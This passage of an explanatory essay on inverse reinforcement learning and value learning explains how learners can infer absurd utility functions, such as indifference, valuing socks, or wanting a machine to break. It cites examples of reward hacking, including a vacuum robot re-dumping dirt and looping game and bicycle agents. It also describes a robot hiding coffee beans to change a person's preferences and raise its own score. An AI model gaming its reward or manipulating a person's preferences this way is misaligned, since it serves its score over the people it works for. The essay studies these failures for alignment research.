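# How an AI that learns a person's utility function from behaviour can reach absurd conclusions

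## What it means to learn a person's utility function from behaviour

In value learning, an AI system infers what a person wants from what they do, then acts on that inference. The inference can match every recorded action and still be absurdly wrong. The system may conclude that a person wants nothing, and so treat them much as it would treat a rock. It may see someone search their drawers for socks every morning and conclude that socks are what they want most in life. If the system can also act on the person, it may replace them with something easier to please and then satisfy that thing's wants completely.

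All three results can come from a learner that works as its designers built it to work. Seeing how takes a small vocabulary.

### Utility, reward, policy and planner

Suppose Ruth makes either coffee or tea every morning. Her utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. It might give 2 to a morning with coffee, 1 to a morning with tea, and 0 to a morning with neither. The absolute size of the numbers doesn't matter, because doubling them all or adding five to each would lead to the same choices.

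A reward function gives a number to each state or step along the way. Grinding the beans might cost Ruth 0.2 and the cup of coffee bring her 2.2; boiling the kettle costs 0.1 and the tea brings 1.1. Rewards build up over time into a utility:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 1, Ruth's two mornings again score 2 and 1. Rohin Shah notes in *What is ambitious value learning?* that the choice between the two kinds of function hardly matters for learning what people want, provided that either can depend on the whole history.

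Ruth's policy describes what she would do in every situation, including ones that never come up, such as the grinder breaking or a guest sleeping next to it. A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns her reward function into her policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) writes this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. An ideal planner would always work out the best course of action from R, but at half past six Ruth reaches for whichever tin is in front.

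### Why infer a reward at all

People usually give a machine a purpose by writing down an objective for it to pursue, an approach that *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls the standard model. This easily goes wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case in which designers reward a vacuum robot for the action of cleaning up dirt, and the best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. Similarly, in the video game CoastRunners, a learning agent never finished the course because a bug let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles. For a task like driving, even writing down the objective can be hard. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) observed that a designer may struggle to specify how the things a good driver cares about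 trade off against one another, although an expert can show it by driving.

Learning an expert's utility function has two advantages over copying the expert's behaviour. The first is that it may allow the machine to outperform the expert. Shah points out that imitation matches human performance at best, so a robot that copies Ruth will forget the milk as often as she does. The hope behind ambitious value learning, his name for learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, is that a more capable optimiser could serve people better than they serve themselves. The second is that a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy and works better when the surroundings change. In a forum post on mis-specified models, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans consider it a hard problem to get from the policies of 1930s drivers to a good policy for a self-driving car, though the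 task is nominally the same. Similarly, "coffee, without much effort" still makes sense as a goal in a kitchen with no coffee machine, where a list of the buttons Ruth presses is useless.

One reader of Shah's post argued that if people cannot write down what they want, they will do no better at writing down how to extract it from data, because human actions are consistent with many goals and somebody still has to specify how to choose among them. Shah largely agreed. He had introduced ambitious value learning to argue that it is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

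On the podcast AXRP (2020), he recalled an argument he no longer accepts: a superintelligent system will look like a maximiser of expected utility, so only the utility function is left to get right, and the natural way to learn it is to watch people. In a comment on the forum post *IRL in general environments*, he complained of repeatedly having to deny that researchers at his institute, CHAI, plan to infer the one true utility function this way. The absurd cases are therefore best taken as tests of an idealised proposal, but they also bear on current methods. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models on people's judgements, among the techniques that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

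### Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for an agent whose behaviour is optimal. The learner knows which states the world can be in, which actions the agent can take, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. Two of their three algorithms start from the agent's entire policy, and the third starts from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to real life.

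"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ng and Russell, 2000) reports that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal in every version of the problem it considers, which it calls degeneracy. To choose among them, the paper uses a heuristic that picks a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms inferior policies by as much as possible. A computer can find this reward function efficiently, but the heuristic gives no particular reason to believe that it describes what the agent wants.

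Nobody behaves optimally every morning, so much of the later work assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · V(a))

V(a) is the value of action a, the total reward that the person can expect to follow from it, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Take coffee at 2 and tea at 1. With β at 0 Ruth chooses by coin toss. With β at 1 she makes coffee on about 73 per cent of mornings, with β at 3 on about 95 per cent, and as β grows without limit she approaches the perfect chooser whom Ng and Russell assumed. A Bayesian learner can then begin with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and multiply it by the probability which that candidate gives to each observed action:

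P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

where sᵢ is the state in which the person took action aᵢ.

Even Ruth's choices in the kitchen don't fully determine her utility function. If she picks coffee on 73 mornings out of 100, a learner can work out that β times the gap in value is about 1, but not β or the gap separately. The gap could be 1 if she chooses fairly reliably, or 10 if she is ten times as erratic. This ambiguity is harmless if β is the same in everything she does, because the two answers differ only in the scale of her utility function. But if she is careless at breakfast and careful in shops, a learner that applies her shopping β everywhere will underestimate how much breakfast matters to her compared with the things she buys.

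A more serious problem is that the formula allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Mindermann and Armstrong grant that noisy rationality explains human behaviour on various data sets better than perfect rationality does, but people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and repeated mistakes of the same kind distort the inference. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that infers a user's goals from key-presses. If the user keeps forgetting a password, the program might infer that the user intends to reset it again and again.

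Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the set-up for two reasons. A robot that adopts the reward function it infers from Ruth will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for Ruth. Classical IRL also assumes that people act efficiently, as if no robot were there, so it doesn't allow for people teaching the robot. They proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, their actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to reveal it.

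In the navigation example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", some cells of a grid carry more reward than others. An expert who is only trying to act well goes to the best spot, and the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. If the expert is trying to teach, they visit both high-reward areas, which gives the robot a better estimate of the whole grid. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proves that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, the parameters of the person's reward function. The same group's off-switch game builds on the robot's uncertainty about θ, which can give it a reason to let a human turn it off.

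The robot still has to interpret the human's behaviour. How an action changes the robot's belief about θ depends on what the robot expects a human with each possible θ to do, so it needs a model of how people act.

### Three unknowns behind one action

One morning Ruth makes tea. She may have wanted tea, or she may have wanted coffee and wrongly thought the beans had run out. Or she may have wanted coffee, known there were beans, and filled the kettle out of habit. A helper who believes she likes tea will buy more of it. One who suspects she was mistaken will tell her there are still beans, and one who suspects habit might move the kettle.

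Schematically,

behaviour = planner(wants, beliefs)

and the learner observes only the left-hand side. (Mindermann and Armstrong fold false beliefs into the planner, which makes the bookkeeping shorter and the problem no easier.) One observed quantity has to fix three unknown ones, and a learner that gets any of them wrong can make up the difference in the other two.

Some of the plainest examples involve mistaken beliefs. When someone walks to a café that has already closed, Steinhardt and Evans note, a learner that assumes people know everything relevant has to infer another motive for the trip, such as a fondness for walking. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation supports a different conclusion about their preferences. Even what counts as an action can depend on the learner's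 model of the person. If a pilot under attack hits back by reflex, the learner has to assume something about the pilot's mental processes, which it never observes, before it can treat the blow as evidence about the pilot's values.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation to study mistakes about planning. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and each day she either works or relaxes. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the learner must infer how much she values having the task done. She puts it off until the last possible day. One learner assumed that Alice chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days, it inferred with very high confidence that the finished paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work on the final day, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it could explain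 the whole sequence only by assuming a great deal of noise. A second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice discounts the future hyperbolically, which means giving too much weight to immediate burdens, a pattern psychologists use to explain procrastination. It never inferred with high confidence that she did not care. The learners reached different conclusions from the same nine choices because the researchers had given them different assumptions about how Alice plans.

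More observation sometimes helps. If someone tells Ruth about the beans and she makes coffee the next day, the mistaken belief looks like the right explanation. But this assumes that she heard, that she believed it, and that she acts on what she believes. People make such assumptions about each other and are often right, but it is unclear where a machine would get them. Mindermann and Armstrong give their learner perfect knowledge of both the human's policy and the environment, so that further observation could teach it nothing, and prove that it still cannot single out one pair of planner and reward function. Shah's equally generous idealisation allows unlimited computing power and the freedom to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, to see what they do. A shortage of data makes the ambiguity worse in practice, but complete data would not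 remove it.

### A wrong answer and a changed person

So far Ruth has stayed the same and the learner has been wrong about her. A robot that wrongly concludes that she loves tea and throws out the coffee machine has made a factual mistake, even if nothing in her behaviour reveals it. A better account of how Ruth plans and what she believes would correct it.

A robot can also fail by changing a person's preferences, even if it infers them correctly. Suppose the coffee machine works on six mornings out of ten and the kettle never breaks. A robot scored on the share of mornings when Ruth gets the drink she prefers will earn 0.6 while she prefers coffee and 1 once she prefers tea. If hiding the coffee beans for a month would turn her into a tea drinker, the robot can raise its score by hiding them. Ruth would then really prefer tea, and more accurate inference would only confirm it. To object,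 we have to judge the robot by what Ruth wanted beforehand, or by some rule about which changes in her are legitimate.

The original assistance game excludes this because it defines θ as static, so nothing the robot does can alter it. Real people's preferences might not be static. Stuart Armstrong raised this worry in a 2016 forum post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. In an appendix to their paper, he and Mindermann offer a test for manipulation, which they define as pushing a person towards situations where the person's policy serves their own reward function very badly. This test would detect a robot that steers Ruth into acting against her tastes. But it needs the right planner and reward function to begin with, and it is less clear what it would show if Ruth now sincerely prefers tea and competently makes it.

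It is also hard to tell from a machine's internal labels whether it is finding out a person's values or bringing them about. *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that calling a process "learning", and giving it some of the properties that learning should have, does not make it learning. A reader commenting on Shah's post raised the same difficulty about people, arguing that someone given different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so watching a person in many simulated lives may never yield one consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and counting everything up to the present as part of them. The reader proposed first learning how the present person would like their life to go, then inferring the full utility function only from such lives. Shah thought this could work, but it assumes that people are not mistaken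 about how they want their lives to go, and the reader conceded that he almost certainly was.

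## A human treated as a rock: rewards that any behaviour satisfies

Tom makes tea every morning. He probably prefers it to coffee, but a learner that assumes only that he chooses optimally could also conclude that he doesn't care what he drinks, since tea would then be as good a choice as any. A rock is optimal in the same sense, because if nothing is worth anything to it, lying still is one of its best plans.

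### Why wanting nothing fits everything

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave an exact condition for a reward function to make a policy optimal. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state of the world. For each action a, let P_a be the table of probabilities that a leads from each state to each other state, and let P* be the same table for whatever the person actually does. A state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of the states that the person's choice leads to:

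V = R + γP\*V, and so V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to states worth more. So P\*V must be at least as large as P_aV in every state, which gives

(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation in this form. If R = 0, the left-hand side is zero, whatever the person does and however the world works. Any other constant reward also works, because if every state gives a reward of c, every state is worth c/(1 − γ), and it makes no difference where an action leads. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the zero reward useless in practice because it makes every policy optimal.

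A pair of numbers can represent Tom's rewards, the first for tea and the second for coffee. His morning choices fit (1, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 0), and rule out only the rewards that put coffee above tea. The first two differ only in scale, which is harmless, but under (0, 0) he has no preference between the two drinks.

Watching Tom in other kitchens doesn't help, because the zero reward satisfies the condition in every one of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise anyone who wants nothing would also have to report that a real tea lover wants nothing, because someone who wants nothing may behave exactly as a tea lover would. The paper therefore gives a weaker guarantee that covers only agents whose reward is not constant. If the agent is indifferent, its algorithm may output anything.

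### What a helper does with an indifferent human

Suppose a household robot concludes that Tom's rewards are (0, 0). Its actions then depend only on whatever else its designers put into its objective. If they included a penalty of 0.001 for the electricity used to boil a kettle, it never boils one. If they included a reward of 0.001 for a clear worktop, it throws the kettle out. Under (1, 0), Tom's tea would count a thousand times as much as either of these. When Tom stands in front of the cupboard, the robot will go round him or push past him, whichever its objective penalises less, as it would with a rock. If its objective contains nothing else, all its actions score the same, and it takes whichever one the code lists first.

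This is mainly a danger for a learner that commits to a single reward function. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several well-known methods arbitrarily pick one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations and then use its policy. A robot that averages over its hypotheses is safer. If it gives 99 per cent probability to (0, 0) and 1 per cent to (1, 0), tea is worth 0.01 to Tom on average and coffee nothing, so it still makes him tea when the penalty for boiling the kettle is 0.001. The hypothesis that Tom is indifferent doesn't affect which drink the robot ranks higher, but it shrinks the stakes a hundredfold, so with a penalty of 0.02 the robot would leave the kettle alone when it shouldn't.

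### A rock that gets everything it wants

The zero reward fits any behaviour because it asks nothing of the agent. Another reward fits any behaviour because it asks for precisely that behaviour:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a is what the agent does in state s, and 0 otherwise

Here π is the agent's policy. Any agent receives 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so every agent is a perfect maximiser of this reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions this reward alongside the constant one and notes that any positive number could replace the 1. On this account, Tom wants to do whatever he does, and the rock wants to lie still.

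R_π singles out one policy, which (0, 0) does not. But it is just that policy in another notation, and equally long, so the learner loses the short, portable description that made a reward function worth inferring. R_π also gives a robot that tries to help Tom little more guidance than (0, 0) did. If the robot locks him in the larder, he will do whatever Tom does when locked in a larder, and score 1 at every step. Every state is worth 1/(1 − γ) to him, so again only the side costs affect the robot's choice.

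The philosopher Dennett (1981) discusses this difficulty in *True Believers*. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the "intentional strategy" reliably predicts its behaviour. The strategy is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett applies this to the lectern in his lecture room, supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The strategy then correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, so the lectern seems to qualify as an agent, and Dennett concedes that anything else would then qualify too.

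Dennett disqualifies the lectern because treating it as having beliefs and desires gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that it would do nothing, and we made up the beliefs and desires to fit. If someone pushed it into the corridor, it would stay there too, and we would have to give it a new belief about where the centre is. Attributing a desire for tea to Tom does help us predict his behaviour. If his kettle breaks, we can expect him to heat the water in a pan, which we couldn't predict from a version of R_π compiled from his ordinary mornings.

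Dennett argues that the pattern is real and doesn't just reflect our ignorance, even if a good enough physicist could predict Tom without mentioning tea. He imagines Martians who use physics to predict a stockbroker's every finger movement as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay for people who work on AI safety, recommends that they debate how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, given what they know about it, rather than whether it is one.

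I think the test is good for ordinary data, where a learner can fit a reward to some of Tom's mornings and check it against the rest.

In the idealised case, Mindermann and Armstrong give their learner the whole policy, including what the person would do if the kettle broke. R_π is compiled from that policy, so it predicts behaviour as well as any other reward. Dennett relies on complexity to rule out rival interpretations. The few states of a simple thermostat could equally well concern the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, but each extra sensor and ability leaves fewer interpretations that fit, until in practice, though never in principle, only one remains. He therefore considers rival interpretations of a human practically negligible. He may be right about Tom, but a machine that sees only Tom's breakfasts is observing something not much more complicated than a thermostat,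 so several interpretations may still fit.

### Assuming indifference away

Most repairs rule out the constant reward. The oldest is Ng and Russell's heuristic, which chooses the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For Tom, the margin is the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee. Doubling both rewards doubles the margin, so the designer has to limit each reward, say to between −1 and 1, and the heuristic then gives (1, −1). The AI concludes that Tom likes tea as much as the limit allows, whether he adores it or only slightly prefers it. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell framed the choice as an optimisation problem and added a penalty on large rewards. For Tom, a penalty below 1 per unit of reward changes nothing, and a penalty above 1 brings back (0, 0).

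*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) instead maximises the gap between the expert's policy and another policy already known to be worse. In its experiments, a few examples of the worse policy were enough to recover a non-degenerate reward. These examples add information that Tom's behaviour lacks, because somebody had to judge them worse, and nobody could supply such examples for the rock.

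Boltzmann models handle the constant reward better. They give an indifferent person an even chance of choosing each drink, so ten teas in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024, and a Bayesian learner would soon consider the constant reward very unlikely. Ruth's 73 coffees in 100 determined only the product of β and the gap in value, which is log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. The size of the gap is still unknown, but it can't be zero, whatever β is.

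This approach depends on the assumption that people who don't care choose at random. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this openly, describing an agent that seeks to diversify its actions. But a man who doesn't care what he drinks may well reach for the same tin of tea every day because it is in front. After a hundred mornings, the learner will conclude that he strongly prefers tea, and that a rock that stayed put all that time strongly prefers lying still. The learner has replaced the error of missing a preference with that of inferring one that doesn't exist.

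The learner can handle the rock correctly by noticing that it had only one action available. The Boltzmann formula then gives that action a probability of 1 under every reward function, so watching the rock teaches the learner nothing. Robohub's *learning preferences by looking at the world* applies similar reasoning to a room with a vase. A vase stays intact only if the person who lives there takes some trouble over it, which few reward functions would lead them to do, so an intact vase is evidence that they value it. Dust settles under most reward functions, so a dusty vase is little evidence either way. To reason like this, the learner has to know what would have happened anyway and what else the person could have done. This is easy with a rock, but it is harder to say whether a man who reaches for the front tin out of habit had the coffee available to him in the relevant sense.

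The Boltzmann formula also doesn't settle why a person sometimes chooses the option they seem to like less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the formula is equivalent to an economic model in which a perfectly rational agent faces random shocks to its rewards. If a person who generally prefers tea makes coffee on 27 mornings in 100, those choices could be mistakes, or the person could have wanted coffee on those mornings. A robot that assumes they were mistakes will bring tea every day, while one that assumes the person wanted coffee should ask which drink they want.

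### How much a known planner gives away

Suppose the learner knows exactly how a person turns rewards into behaviour, including the value of β and the discount factor γ. Cao and colleagues work out what it can then recover, for an agent who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. They write λ for the weight on the bonus, which corresponds to 1/β. For a given policy π, take any function v that assigns a value to each state. There is exactly one reward function that produces both π and v:

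f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a leads to)

The policy puts no restriction on v. An action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads, and we can infer only the total from behaviour. A kitchen with ten states and two actions has 20 rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The policy determines ten independent numbers and leaves the other ten free. Researchers call the free part reward shaping, and it can make a means look like an end. A constant reward fits the behaviour only if the person chooses evenly among all actions in every state.

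Cao and colleagues add that maximum-entropy methods, among the most widely used, in effect set v to a constant and λ to 1. This tacitly assumes that the person is myopic. Such a learner gets a definite answer, but the assumption supplies the part that the behaviour leaves undetermined.

If rewards can also depend on how an action turns out, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β fixes the reward only up to shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose Ruth's coffee machine works on six mornings in ten. If a cup of coffee is worth 2 to her and a breakdown 0, trying the machine is worth 1.2 on average. It is also worth 1.2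 if coffee is worth 0 and a breakdown 3. A learner that saw every choice she made in this kitchen could therefore conclude that she tries the machine each morning hoping it will break.

As long as the machine stays equally unreliable, this makes no difference to which drink the robot recommends. If somebody repairs it, the robot will assign no value to the coffee and steer her towards tea. If the robot is free to tamper with the machine, it will break it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, the learned reward can take any average value. It could be zero for every action, in which case any behaviour would satisfy it and the robot would again be treating Ruth as a rock in her new kitchen. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, so a learner that attaches them only to states and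 actions avoids this particular problem.

Observing behaviour in more than one environment can help a great deal, and Cao and colleagues show that two are typically enough. If we assume that two people share a reward function, and they discount the future differently or live in sufficiently different surroundings, then either no reward function fits both or exactly one does, up to an added constant. The two could also be the same person in different places, such as Ruth at home and Ruth in a holiday flat. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" means. The method fails if shaping the true reward in one way for the first environment and in another way for the second can produce the same new reward, and that reward differs from the true one by more than a constant. Even when the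 method works in principle, small errors in estimating the two policies can become large errors in the reward if the environments are nearly alike.

The guarantee assumes that Ruth wants the same things on holiday as at home and chooses equally reliably in both places, and that the learner knows how reliably she chooses. Without that knowledge, the guarantee is weaker. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes perfect optimality, which leaves the learner no choice frequencies from which to measure the strength of preferences. The learner therefore needs suitably chosen environments and recovers the reward only up to scale and an added constant.

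Observing someone up to a deadline can replace observing them in a second environment. On Ruth's last morning before she moves house, nothing she does in the kitchen affects later breakfasts, so her choices reflect only what she wants that morning. On earlier mornings, her choices also reflect their effects on later breakfasts. Cao and colleagues prove that comparing her choices across mornings can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same from day to day, the learner knows what the final state is worth to her, and her actions can take her through the states in enough different ways.

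The learner could also ask Ruth to compare short stretches of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who makes Boltzmann-style errors in such comparisons. With unlimited comparisons and a known β, the learner recovers the reward of everything that can happen. A person who never made errors would reveal less. If Ruth says that coffee is better 73 times out of 100, the learner can work out from the frequency how much better, but if she says it every time, the learner finds out only which she prefers. The extra information comes entirely from the assumed form of her errors, and many other kinds of error would not provide it.

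Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Even a mistake about a single number in the model can matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a reward inferred at one discount factor and used at another. Suppose Ruth's discount factor is 0.9 a day and her robot plans for her with 0.99. In all but trivial environments, there is a second reward function, R†, that can be added to her true one in any amount, positive or negative, without changing her behaviour. At the robot's discount factor, however, R† ranks some policies above others. If the inferred reward includes enough of R†, the robot will rank Ruth's possible futures almost entirely by R†, or by its opposite, even though that reward correctly predicts everything she does.

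## A human treated as a seeker of socks: means mistaken for ends

Nina works at home in a flat with a stone floor. Every morning before she starts, she takes a pair of socks from a drawer in the bedroom, because she likes to have warm feet while she works. A household robot in the bedroom records whether she goes to the drawer or walks past it. It is considering two explanations: that she values holding socks, and that she values having warm feet at work.

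Suppose each explanation assigns a reward of 1 to the thing Nina values and subtracts 0.1 for going to the drawer. On an ordinary morning, fetching socks scores 0.9 under either explanation and walking past scores 0. The mornings when she forgets don't help the robot tell the explanations apart, because a Boltzmann-rational Nina with β = 3 would go to the drawer on about 94 per cent of mornings under both. After ten years the robot would be as unsure which explanation is right as it was on the first day.

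The robot now has enough money to either fill the house with socks or install a heated floor. If it piles socks up to the window sills, Nina can't reach her desk, but she could pick up a fresh pair every minute, or 480 pairs in an eight-hour day. She would stop going to the sock drawer if the robot installed the heated floor instead.

| | Holding socks is good | Warm feet at work are good |
|---|---|---|
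| Ordinary morning | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| House filled with socks | 480 | 0 |
| Heated floor | 0 | 1 |

Averaging over hypotheses protected Tom because the hypothesis that he wanted nothing added nothing to the average, but it doesn't protect Nina. Even if the robot thinks it 99 per cent likely that she wants warm feet, filling the house with socks scores 4.8 on average and heating the floor scores 0.99. The robot would heat the floor only if it gave the sock reward a probability below about 1 in 480. The figure of 480 assumes that every pair counts equally, but the robot has no evidence for this because it has only seen her take one pair a day. If only the first pair counted, a robot sure of the sock reward would have no reason to fill the house, but it still wouldn't heat the floor.

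Unlike the zero reward, the sock reward makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. In a hotel with a heated floor, Nina would probably walk past the drawer, and if the robot saw this, the sock reward would lose most of its support. But the robot has to choose before it has seen any such morning.

### Reward and value

Warm feet are a terminal goal for Nina if she wants them for their own sake. Socks are an instrumental goal, because she wants them for what they lead to. Warm feet may be instrumental too, if she wants them only so that she can concentrate. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) quotes Hume's version of this regress: a man exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. The distinction is easy to draw in chess. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*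 that a player cares about protecting the queen only as far as it helps to win, so a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position is exactly right.

In the mathematics, the distinction between ends and means becomes one between reward and value. The reward of a state is what the state itself is worth to the person. Its value, V(s), is the total discounted reward the person can expect from that state onward.

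Suppose γ is 0.9 for each step of Nina's morning. Holding socks has a reward of 0, but it leads in the next step to being at the desk with warm feet, which has a reward of 1. Holding socks therefore has a value of 0.9. Standing barefoot in the bedroom, about to start work, has a value of 0. If somebody heats the floor, standing there barefoot also leads to warm feet, and its value rises to 0.9. The socks then give her no advantage, although the rewards have not changed.

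People choose actions for their value, which includes what those actions lead to. A learner that sees someone reliably seek out a state can easily conclude that the state itself is rewarding, when the person wanted only what came after it. This mistake may do no harm in the environment where the learner observed the person. But value depends on how the rest of the world works and what the person plans to do next, so a learner that records value as reward will be wrong when either changes.

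### When a bonus for progress is harmless

Programmers sometimes reward means on purpose. An agent that gets nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so they add small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated bicycle that has to ride along a row of positions to a goal worth 100 points, losing 1 point for each move. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, the bicycle gains 2 by going forward and loses 1 by going back. Each round trip therefore gains 1 point, and with no time limit the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who saw similar behaviour in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal without punishing it for driving away, and it drove in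 circles around the starting point.

The remedy is to subtract 3 for every move away from the goal. A trip there and back then loses 2, just as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

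For a plan that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All plans that start from the same state gain or lose the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), when there is no discounting this means that the additions must cancel out around any loop.

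Klassen adds that the best potential to use is the optimal value function. A reward can therefore include value, provided that it is added as a difference between states. The robot may credit Nina for picking up her socks if it subtracts that credit when she moves on to the desk. The sock reward includes no such subtraction, so a day of picking up socks scores very highly.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best plan unchanged in every environment, but only if the bonus depends on where an action actually leads. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) explains how this guarantee can fail when the reward depends only on the state and the action. To include shaping in such a reward, the learner has to fill in the next state from the environment it learned in, and in a new environment the same action may lead somewhere else.

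Suppose Nina keeps her socks in the top drawer, and the robot has learned a reward of 1 for opening that drawer, −1 for leaving the bedroom with socks, and 1 for warm feet at the desk. Ignoring discounting and the penalty for walking, the top drawer scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the bottom drawer scores 0, so the robot correctly prefers the top one. Then she moves the socks to the bottom drawer. Opening the top drawer still earns 1, and the −1 doesn't apply because she leaves without socks, so a morning with cold feet scores 1. The bottom drawer scores only −1 + 1 = 0, so the robot will send her to the drawer with no socks in it.

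*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the same failure in a maze. Rewards that depended on both state and action encouraged the agent to follow its old path, even though that path was blocked in the test maze. A reward with little shaping transferred well. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward disentangled if it gives the same best policy as the true reward however the environment's workings change. The paper proves that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can recover such a reward if the true reward depends only on the state and the transition probabilities meet a further condition. Restricting rewards to states would prevent the mistake about the drawers, but it wouldn't rule out the sock reward, since holding socks is a state.

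### How little confusion it takes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that treating means as ends can produce the worst outcome available, even though it rewards a robot for being in states that a person would want to pass through. Their first example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice fits both explanations, and an assistant that wrongly assumes she likes the taste will serve her more of what she dislikes.

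The formal example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In each state the agent can stay or move. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, and leads to the instrumental goal. From there, moving always leads to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step in the long run.

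For Nina, the common state might be an ordinary day, on which tickets for a good concert go on sale with probability ε. The instrumental goal is a day queuing in the cold for a ticket, and the terminal goal is the concert. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, going to every concert she can earns her

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) ≈ 1.12 a day

Joining the queue and staying there forever earns −1 a day. No policy earns less, and she would be better off never leaving home.

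When the aim is a long-run average, Marklund and colleagues measure a state's value by how much reward above that average it leads to. A day in the queue has a reward 1 lower than an ordinary day, but its value is about 16.8 higher because the concert comes next. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − w)r + wV

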